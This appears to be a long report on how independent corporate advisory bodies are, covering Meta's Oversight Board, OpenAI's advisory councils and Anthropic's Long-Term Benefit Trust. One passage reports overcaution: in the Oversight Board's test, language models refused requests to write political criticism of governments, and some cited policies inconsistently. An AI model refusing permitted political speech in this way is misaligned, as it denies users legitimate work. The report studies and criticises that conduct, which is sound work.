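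| Replacing the corporate trustee | Individual trustees, by more than 66% | Must consent, and names the successor |
| Choosing the first board members | Meta, which could pick up to four, who also became the first chairs | Free choice |
| Choosing later members and renewing terms | The board and Meta, under the board's charter; the trustees make the formal appointment | Shared |
| Removing a board member | Individual trustees, for failing in their duties | None |
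| Amending the trust agreement | Individual trustees and corporate trustee | Must consent |
| Amending the charter | Individual trustees and a majority of board members | Must consent |
| Amending the company agreement | Individual trustees and corporate trustee | Must consent only to changes in the clause on planning meetings |
| Setting up another company or moving money to another trust | Individual trustees and corporate trustee | Must consent |
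| Dissolving the company | Individual trustees and corporate trustee | Must consent |

To remove a board member, Meta would first need trustees willing to do it. Replacing enough of them could take years, and the new trustees would still have to find that the member had broken a rule. Meta's influence over the trustees is more direct. They can serve any number of five-year terms, and Meta can end their service when each term runs out. A trustee who wants to keep a well-paid post is therefore in much the same position as an international judge who hopes for renomination.

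The grounds for removing a trustee early are also loose. Meta may remove a trustee once anyone, in any country, has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain crimes. The agreement doesn't require an investigation, let alone a conviction. Since the board rules on posts that governments want removed, someone could plausibly file a politically motivated complaint against a trustee.

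The trustees must also confirm to Meta each year that they know of no conflicts of interest, apart from any that Meta has approved. As with the European Commission's panel, the recipient of the advice helps decide which outside interests are acceptable. Meta's approval matters less than the Commission's, because the trustees do not decide cases.

Amending the charter requires the consent of Meta, the trustees and most of the board members, so Meta can't rewrite the board's powers by itself after an unwelcome ruling. It also can't dissolve the board's company by itself, the way Google dissolved ATEAC. In Hanretty and Koop's terms, the trustees and board members are veto players. But Meta has a veto too, so the board can't leave Meta without its permission.

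At least twice a year, the trustees, the board's co-chairs and senior staff meet Meta to plan ahead. They discuss staffing, budgets and the board's goals, and Meta describes upcoming products and policies that may affect the board's work. The agreement forbids any discussion of particular cases. The meetings are useful because the board needs to know what Meta is planning. But the co-chairs also regularly discuss spending there with the company that funds the board, a few weeks or months after criticising it.

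### Rulings and recommendations

The board issues binding decisions on individual posts and non-binding recommendations on policy. Meta has committed to restoring a post if the board decides it should. If the board recommends changing the rule that led to the removal, Meta can refuse but must reply within 60 days, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026).

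The board's power to bind Meta is weaker in law than the word "binding" suggests. In the trust agreement, Meta says only that it "intend[s] to follow" the board's decisions on content. The company agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so a user who won a case could not use it to sue Meta for not restoring a post. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, notes that the decisions look like court rulings but "technically bind no one". Even if defying the board would be a breach of contract, as Schuett and colleagues thought, the only party likely to sue would be the board's own company, which depends on Meta for money.

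Binding decisions also reach very few users. When Meta announced new funding in 2022, the Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals, issued 25 binding decisions and made 118 nonbinding policy recommendations. The board has its greatest influence through these recommendations, because one that changes a rule can affect everyone who uses Facebook.

The duty to respond is therefore the most useful part of the design for anyone building an advisory body at an AI company. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to answer AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on its private models.

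Meta can decline a recommendation, or accept it and then take years to act on it. Neither the trust agreement nor the company agreement sets a penalty for a late or empty answer. But the duty to reply does create a list of requests and answers that outsiders can check. According to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's fifteenth report on its dealings with the board, the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

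### What counts as implemented

The board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That would be an impressive rate for a body that cannot compel the company to change its policies, though how impressive depends on who is counting and what they count.

Meta tracks its own progress in twice-yearly reports. The board assesses that progress separately and distinguishes changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information from those it has only reported. This matters because only Meta can see most of its moderation systems. Social Media Today repeats the 75% figure as evidence of the board's value, but does not separate full implementation from partial, or demonstrated changes from reported ones.

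Some of the changes are easy to verify. The board recommended that Meta tell users exactly why it removed their posts, including whether a government had asked for the removal. In its July 2026 report, the board accepts that Meta did this in 2024 and published evidence that the notices reached users. According to Turner, notification rates for removals that followed formal government reports rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

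A percentage also gives a clearer notification the same weight as a change to a rule on hate speech. A board that wanted a high score could recommend more small changes like the notification and fewer changes to major rules. There is no evidence that the board has done this deliberately, but its members learn over time what Meta is likely to accept. The 25% of recommendations that Meta did not implement could include the most important ones.

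The board's defenders and critics tend to focus on different parts of this record. Turner calls the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and credits it with helping Meta through some of its most complex decisions. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* says the board has done some good work but takes too few cases and can spend most of a year on one, even when a post has credibly incited political violence. It also says the board has largely faded from public view since 2021, when Meta asked it whether to ban Donald Trump permanently and the board returned the decision to Meta.

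The board has improved many of Meta's procedures, but it is far too slow to protect most people from a wrong decision while the decision still matters to them.

### Cross-check

The Trump case also exposed a limit on what the board could see. Facebook's cross-check programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before the company acted against them. Facebook did not mention the programme when it referred the case, even though the case concerned how to treat political leaders. The board learned of it only by asking whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process, and Facebook then suggested that cross-check affected a small number of decisions.

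In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal documents showing that Facebook's cross-check programme was much larger than the company had described. The following month, the board reported publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. Facebook conceded that its description had been misleading, agreed to share documents and asked the board for a full opinion, which the board published in December 2022.

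The board's right to ask Meta questions had not been enough, because the board did not know which questions to ask. Only a leak revealed the size of the programme. After that, the board's freedom to criticise Meta in public helped it get the documents. Axon's confidentiality agreements would have prevented its advisors from making a similar public complaint about a product still in development.

### The January 2025 changes

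In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and withdrew some hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, which it would now remove only if users reported them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics were asking what the board was for, since Mark Zuckerberg had once justified it by saying that Facebook should not make so many important decisions alone.

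It is not entirely clear whether Meta consulted the board first. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying what it had done to assess their effect on human rights. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* took this to mean that the board had not expected the changes. The board did not quite say that, and Meta could have given it some warning in private. But if Meta had properly consulted the board, the board would have known what assessment the company had done.

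Meta was probably within its rights either way. It is supposed to bring relevant policy plans to the planning meetings, but the company agreement doesn't require it to wait for a meeting before making an announcement. Meta can ask the board for an advisory opinion on a major policy but doesn't have to. The board's strongest right, to a public answer, applies only after it has made a recommendation, and it had no right to a hearing beforehand.

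The board made 17 recommendations afterwards, including that Meta assess whether the changes would do more harm in some parts of the world than in others, and that it report every six months on Community Notes, the system of user-written notes that was replacing fact-checkers. Meta promised to answer within 60 days, according to The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes as Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*. In cases decided under Meta's new approach, the board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms and ordered it to take down other posts that contained racist slurs. Meta told Reuters that it welcomed the decisions that favoured free expression, and did not comment on the removal orders.

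Later in 2025, Meta asked the board how it should extend Community Notes to other countries. This gave the board a useful chance to influence the system's spread, but much less say than if Meta had consulted it about whether to adopt the system.

### Money given and money promised

Meta has given the board more financial security than any other company panel described so far, mainly by putting money into an irrevocable trust, from which it cannot take the money back. Meta can swap assets in the trust for others of equal value, an arrangement made for tax reasons, but the corporate trustee decides whether the values match. If the individual trustees conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining assets go to organisations that protect free expression, so Meta would not get the money back by closing the board.

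The trust began with $100, and Meta announced a contribution of $130 million in 2019, before the board had heard a case. Meta announced another $150 million in 2022. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, Shopifreaks reports.

On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected layoffs. (Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) is the source for the 2 April date.) Two weeks before the report, Meta had published Turner's praise of the board as a model for the industry.

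In late May, Meta agreed to add $13 million. Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would go into the irrevocable trust and secure the board's operations through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases to the board and answer its recommendations publicly. The $13 million is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, although the trust may still have had money left from earlier funding.

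None of this breached the trust agreement. "Irrevocable" applies only to money already contributed, and the agreement requires no further contributions, apart from a minor exception for insurance. The strength of any pledge made outside the agreement depends on the pledge's own terms. The trust therefore protects the board from a sudden loss of funds after a particular ruling, but that protection shrinks as the board spends the money. Individual members have reasonable job security, but once the balance is low, the board as a whole depends on Meta for new funding.

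The corporate trustee also sends Meta monthly financial statements, so Meta can see when the trust's funding will need renewing. The trustees can't easily make the money last longer by investing it, because the agreement limits them to a fund of low-risk US government securities unless Meta consents to something else. Only an endowment large enough to cover the board's costs from investment returns would remove the need to ask for more.

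When Meta gave the $150 million, the chair of the trust, Stephen Neal, called it "a vote of confidence in the work of the Board". He presumably meant this as thanks, but if Meta can express confidence in the board by giving it new funding, it can also express displeasure by withholding it.

According to Platformer, Meta cut the budget because it was moving moderation work from people to automated systems and looking for savings to help pay for its AI infrastructure. There is no good evidence that the cut was a punishment, but the board would lose its staff whatever the motive. A change in corporate plans also ended DeepMind's panel of health reviewers.

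Platformer's sources also said that Meta had recently referred fewer cases and policy questions to the board. This matters less than it would for most advisors. Users can appeal to the board directly and the board chooses which appeals to hear, so Meta can't leave it without work. But Meta could still choose not to refer its own hardest questions, which users may not know about.

### Criticism after the cuts

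The board has continued to criticise Meta. On 4 June 2026, a week after news of the extra $13 million, it raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). In September it criticised the company's rules for AI deepfakes, as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. A month later it objected to Meta's removal of posts about a Brazilian election and the anti-Trump "No Kings" protests. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression.

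A frightened board would not have made these statements. The members also have less to fear from Meta than the budget dispute suggests. Most advisors have other work, and anyone who joined in 2020 would reach the nine-year limit in 2029, soon after the current funding runs out. The staff are more exposed because their jobs depend on the budget.

Public criticism is only part of the board's work, though, and money affects how much of the rest it can do. With fewer staff, it would probably hear fewer cases or take longer over them, and Platformer's main complaints before the cuts were already that it heard too few and took too long. Its decisions could stay just as blunt while covering less of what Meta does. Meanwhile, the board's remit was growing. It had previously dealt with individual posts but had now agreed to review account bans as well. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand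 its powers in 2026* described plans for a pilot.

The board's independence will face a harder test when Meta decides what to do after 2028. If the board's tone softens as that decision approaches, the board would resemble the judges in Pennsylvania and Washington whose sentences changed as elections came nearer. The 2026 rulings can't show whether that will happen, because the board had just received its money when it issued them.

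### Testing other companies' models

The board has long wanted to work for companies besides Meta, which would make it less dependent on one source of money. At the start of 2026, *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) announced that the board would expand its work to help the wider technology industry, focusing on AI and young people.

In July it published its first test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers put seven questions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Some questions asked for flyers or poems criticising a government or its leader. The models refused 34% of these requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that allow it. The researchers sent the questions from Australia, where the laws of the restrictive countries do not apply. Even so, Google's Gemini 3 Pro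 declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then criticised Donald Trump or King Charles III without mentioning the policy.

The models were no more likely to refuse when the researchers asked for an opinion on a restrictive government. But when the models gave opinions, they more often advised against protesting such governments, usually because of the danger to protesters. That advice may be sensible for someone living under one, so it is weaker evidence of censorship than the refusals to write flyers.

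*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* acknowledges that the study used a small number of prompts, that models change often, and that the outputs can't show whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. The board asked AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer.

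The board was more independent of the other five companies than it is of Meta, because none of them appointed its trustees or paid for its work. It also tested one of Meta's models, and the report states that Meta had "no role in this research". But the board could study the models only through ordinary commercial services, and no company was obliged to answer it. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the board had no formal way to influence the companies it had tested, and that none had publicly shown interest in working with it.

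Board members have kept making the case, in an October 2026 open letter on AI oversight and in articles such as *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Yoshino and Lemos (2026). Testing companies while hoping to be hired by them creates some tension. The July report does not seem to have been softened for that reason, but a board that needed new clients to replace Meta's money would have a motive to go easy on the companies it tests.

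Winning a client might not be enough. Platformer reported that one option under discussion in the spring was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Under the 2019 agreement, the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company, move money to another trust or amend the charter. In April, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed an Engadget report that Meta had so far declined to move forward with the board's plan to work with others. The Engadget story, *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, also quoted Platformer's observation that Meta "has long encouraged the board to seek additional funding sources". The previous December, Carozza had described the board's talks with AI companies as "really preliminary".

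## OpenAI's advisory councils and the dispute over adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI reportedly objected in January 2026 to "adult mode", a product that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. OpenAI kept working on it. The public didn't learn of the objection until The Wall Street Journal reported it in March, and OpenAI shelved the product later that month. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, publishes its disagreements with Meta under its own name.

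### The Expert Council

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025. Its eight members were mostly academics who study technology and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their job as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy ways for people of all ages to use AI.

OpenAI chose the members itself. Earlier that year it had informally consulted many of them, for example about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager might be in distress. It then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Informal consultation is a sensible way to find useful advisors, but it also lets a company see how people advise before deciding whether to appoint them. The January objection suggests that OpenAI's selection process did not keep critics out.

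Ars Technica's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that the council had no suicide prevention expert and that its first meeting had focused on AI's benefits. One member, Munmun De Choudhury, said that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all". A unanimous objection to adult mode from a council that included her is more telling than one from people who had always opposed AI companionship.

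OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council therefore had no power to delay a release, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The company promised regular check-ins and meetings, but did not mention pay, length of service, grounds for removal, access to documents or any duty to reply to advice.

By June 2026, the same announcement, still dated October 2025, listed only six members. Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford, and Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, were no longer among them. They may have left for ordinary reasons, but readers cannot tell from OpenAI's page whether they resigned, were dismissed or finished their work.

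### Altman's announcement

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December. Altman had not warned OpenAI's employees, and the timing frustrated some of them, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting. It is not public whether the council members knew. OpenAI's teams had met them in person the week before and could have asked them about the plan then.

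Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the policy to film ratings, which restrict children's viewing but not adults'. He wrote that OpenAI would still protect younger users and respond appropriately to people in a mental-health crisis, but would let users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

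Altman's argument is a good answer to people who think erotica is immoral. It also partly answers the worry that adults will become too attached to a chatbot, since adults are allowed to take other risks with their own well-being. It doesn't address the worry that children will get access, because that depends on whether the age checks work.

### From the objection to the shelving

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on the project, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the erotica. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing cases in which people had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

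According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. If so, the January meeting came too late to be a real consultation. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* also describes OpenAI as pressing on despite the council's reservations, but both outlets relied on the Journal, so their accounts are not independent.

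Some employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships. TechRadar, citing the Journal, reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and concerned an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the timing alone could have discouraged other employees from objecting. Most of the council's members risked less by objecting because they had jobs at universities, hospitals or other organisations.

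In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. It said it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" but still planned to release adult mode. The Journal then published its account of the council's objection. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company told the newspaper that it would first conduct long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments. It did not rule out launching the feature one day.

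### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after the council objected, so the objection was not enough by itself to stop it, though it may have contributed. The research OpenAI promised on emotional attachment closely matches the council's first concern. But OpenAI had other reasons to worry about attachment, including at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That same week, OpenAI listed those lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors.

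The age checks were another serious problem. OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is an adult, and at one point it misjudged about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that rate could have given about 12 million of them access to erotic chats. OpenAI told the Journal that the system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10%, which The Next Web took to mean that the software misclassified one user in ten. Unlike the Journal's measure, that rate would include adults whom the software mistook for children. On either measure, the system was not ready. But a company can improve an age check, so these errors explain a delay better than they explain an indefinite halt.

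Engineers also had trouble with the models, which OpenAI had trained to avoid sexual content. When the training data included such content, the models produced illegal scenarios, including incest and bestiality, that were hard to filter out.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web thought their objection might have been decisive, which is plausible but is the outlet's own judgment.

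OpenAI was also narrowing its business. In the same week, it announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through as a result. Investors wanted OpenAI to concentrate on a "super app" combining ChatGPT with coding tools. OpenAI might have cut adult mode for similar business reasons even if the council had approved it.

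The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists these explanations without ranking them. The available evidence doesn't support a ranking, because all the pressures pushed toward the same decision and several peaked within the same few weeks. They may also have reinforced one another, with the council influencing the decision through other people. An investor worried about OpenAI's reputation could have read the "suicide coach" remark in the Journal, and an employee could have cited the council when arguing with a manager.

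The postponement in early March came before the Journal's report, so publicity about the council's objection cannot have caused it, though it might have helped turn the postponement into an indefinite halt. The council's influence would be easier to judge if it alone opposed a profitable product that worked well.

### Dissent by leak

The public learned of the council's objection because unnamed people told a newspaper. OpenAI has published no rule that entitles members to make their disagreements public. It promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", which leaves OpenAI to decide what to share. Members may have contracts that allow or forbid them to publish, but none is public.

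A leak is a poor substitute for a right to dissent publicly. Readers learned the council's two main arguments, but not the evidence behind them or whether any safeguards would have satisfied the members. They also learned that an OpenAI advisor had used the phrase "sexy suicide coach", but the advisor was unnamed, so nobody could ask what it meant. Axon's board, by contrast, published its objection to the school drones within days, and readers knew who its members were.

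Objections that make good headlines are also more likely to leak. The dispute over adult mode interested a national newspaper because it involved sex, suicide and a famous company, but an equally serious complaint about how ChatGPT words its replies to people in distress might never have come out. And a company that expects leaks has a reason to tell its advisors less.

Anonymity protected the Journal's source, who may have been an employee rather than a council member. It gave the members less protection from OpenAI, which had briefed them and presumably knew who had objected. They were safer because they had all objected, so OpenAI could not remove the dissenters without replacing the whole council, which would have been hard to explain.

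### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025, while trying to restructure, OpenAI appointed four advisors to a commission on the charitable work of the nonprofit that controls it: the labour leader Dolores Huerta, the former newspaper publisher Monica Lozano, the physician and former foundation head Robert Ross, and the lawyer Jack Oliver (OpenAI, 2025). Daniel Zingale, a former advisor to California governors, convened them. They had 90 days to submit findings to OpenAI's board.

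The commission's timing made some observers suspicious. OpenAI needed California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, to approve its restructuring, and Fortune (2025) suggested that such a prominent commission could help the company show that it still cared about its nonprofit mission. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit was not "going anywhere", but that left open whether the nonprofit would still control the business.

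The commission went beyond philanthropy and said the nonprofit should stay in control of OpenAI because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025). A body chosen only for good publicity would have had little reason to raise the subject.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It reported that OpenAI had given it "unfettered access" to the company's most senior AI researchers, and that the commission had initiated every engagement "on our terms". This is more access than OpenAI has publicly promised the Expert Council. However, access to researchers does not necessarily include access to restructuring plans, and the commission does not seem to have had a written right to either.

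OpenAI's board posted the report, called the commission "independent" and thanked it for "valuable input", but did not say which recommendations it would follow. The recommendations included emergency grants to community organisations and a "Philanthropy Corps" of researchers and others who would help charities use AI. The commission was only a "temporary advisory board", as AP News' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) described it, so it was poorly placed to press for an answer. Like a National Academies study committee, it had no long-term seats for the company to threaten. But the National Academies remain after a committee disbands, and this commission had no such institution behind it.

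Ross joined the Expert Council three months after the commission reported. An advisor who hopes for another appointment has much the same motive to please as a judge who wants another term. There is no sign that Ross acted on that motive, since the commission asked for stronger nonprofit oversight and the council's objection to adult mode was reportedly unanimous. But a company that appoints the same people to several panels can reward them with new appointments, even if it doesn't renew their terms.

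### The mathematicians' terms

OpenAI also described AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, as independent, and with better reason. The members OpenAI first approached had set up their own group instead of joining a company board. OpenAI then publicly accepted freedoms for the group that it has never published for the Expert Council. In *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, a report on a Russian technology site, Darth Sahara (2026) writes that the mathematicians could offer advice OpenAI had not requested, comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics and publish their own conclusions. The group could also change its membership without OpenAI's consent.

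OpenAI excluded the development of its internal mathematical models from the subjects on which the mathematicians would advise it. This may help explain why OpenAI did not address AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, since it could have regarded the request as outside the group's remit. AGMAI could still make the request because it was free to give unsolicited advice. If advisors lacked that freedom, a company could keep them away from the most important question by defining their task narrowly.

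The mathematicians also had more bargaining power than most advisors. Hairer explained that OpenAI first approached some of them in response to a public statement criticising AI companies' conduct in mathematics, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by late September. If all nine members had refused, OpenAI would have struggled to find replacements whom the field respected. A clear plurality of respondents to the group's survey of mathematicians also supported its proposals. This made the advice harder to dismiss as nine people's opinion, although Hairer acknowledged that the group was not a representative sample.

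Some mathematicians doubted the arrangement. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer, observed that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had cared to. But a group like AGMAI still adds something, because employees could not have publicly asked the company to stop. Some mathematicians, including a member of the group, also found the way it was created confusing, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI залучила незалежну групу математиків для оцінки результатів ШІ* (2026), which summarised a report in The Verge.

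| | Expert Council | Nonprofit Commission | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | OpenAI | OpenAI | The mathematicians; OpenAI approached some of them first |
| Who pays? | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Members are unpaid; the Institute for Advanced Study provides legal, IT and communications support |
| Who can remove? | No published rule | No published rule; its work was temporary | OpenAI has no say over membership |
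| What can they see? | Briefings and meetings; no published right to information | Senior researchers, without restriction by the commission's account | What OpenAI shares; no published right to information |
| Who may speak publicly? | No published right for members | No published right, but OpenAI posted the full report | The group and its members, subject to confidentiality |
| Must the company answer? | No published duty | No published duty; the board gave a general reply | No published duty; OpenAI said it had drawn on the advice |

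OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council can't be compared in the same way, because nothing appears to have been published about its members or powers. Outsiders have no basis for calling it independent, and if it disagreed with OpenAI, they would not know whom to ask.

AGMAI has the strongest protections of the three bodies in the table, but the Expert Council may be better placed to change a product, because its members heard about adult mode while OpenAI was still building it. The mathematicians began work after OpenAI's model had produced the results, when the main decision left was how to release them. OpenAI could give the Expert Council the same freedom to publish without ending its early briefings, if members kept genuine trade secrets and users' private information confidential.

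## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Expert Council objected to adult mode, but the company could keep working on it because it had asked the council only for advice. Two other groups have legal power over leading AI companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Managers who dislike either body's decision can't just ignore it. They have to change the rules, replace the body's members, or make the decision too damaging to maintain. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, and the company's staff and investors made that decision too damaging to maintain in less than five days.

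### How Anthropic's trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The trust is supposed to help keep Anthropic to its purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, trustees are meant to act independently, have no financial stake in the company, and between them know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

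Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees have chosen their successors since, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the current procedure, based on the final prospectus. The trust has five seats. Trustees fill a vacancy by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Each term lasts one year, and trustees may serve any number of terms.

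Anthropic's trustees serve one-year renewable terms. Such terms would be a poor design for a court, but they are less dangerous here because fellow trustees decide who stays. By contrast, Meta can decline to reappoint the trustees behind its Oversight Board when their terms end.

Anthropic still has some influence over the choice of trustees. It has said that trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that receives the advance notice of new trustees. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent of management, but Amodei can serve because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust controls its board.

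The table lists the trustees, and the directors they have put on the board.

| Seat | Holder | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee (chair) | Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
| Trustee | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 |
| Trustee | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Trustee | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 |
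| Trustee | Vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus | August 2026 |
| Director | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Director | Chris Liddell, former White House official | February 2026 |
| Director | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 |
| Director | Vacant in early October 2026 | May 2026 |

None of the four trustees became known through AI safety research, although the filing lists that field first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a technical safety argument themselves will depend on Anthropic's staff, or on experts they hire, to explain it.

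### From one share to four directors

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on general stockholder business, but its holder can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The general vote decides the other three seats. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote through another special share, Class F. Public investors who bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 split the remaining 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders however many shares they hold.

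According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms.

The trustees choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide which models to build and release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or elect new directors who would.

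Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as having a more direct power to block major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, describes a narrower power in the charter in force before the listing. Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust could use its directors to prevent them. Axon's advisors had no such warning when the company announced its school drones.

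The trust has been entitled to elect four directors since February 2026, but until at least October it had four in place for only a few weeks. Narasimhan became the fourth on 14 April. That count includes Liddell, whom loops attributes to the trust by process of elimination, because Anthropic's announcement did not say who had elected him. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. The trust lost its majority by leaving his seat empty, since the board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

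According to Zinner's account of the final terms, the trustees can fill only three of the seven board seats by themselves, because one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but it did not give the threshold. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference that uses an AI model to check its entries, puts it at 85% of voting power under an earlier charter. That figure may be out of date.

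In Anthropic's September 2026 charter, loops found no clause letting stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholder. So loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and urged the company to publish it.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which carries a vote only on limited matters. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold shares with no general vote.

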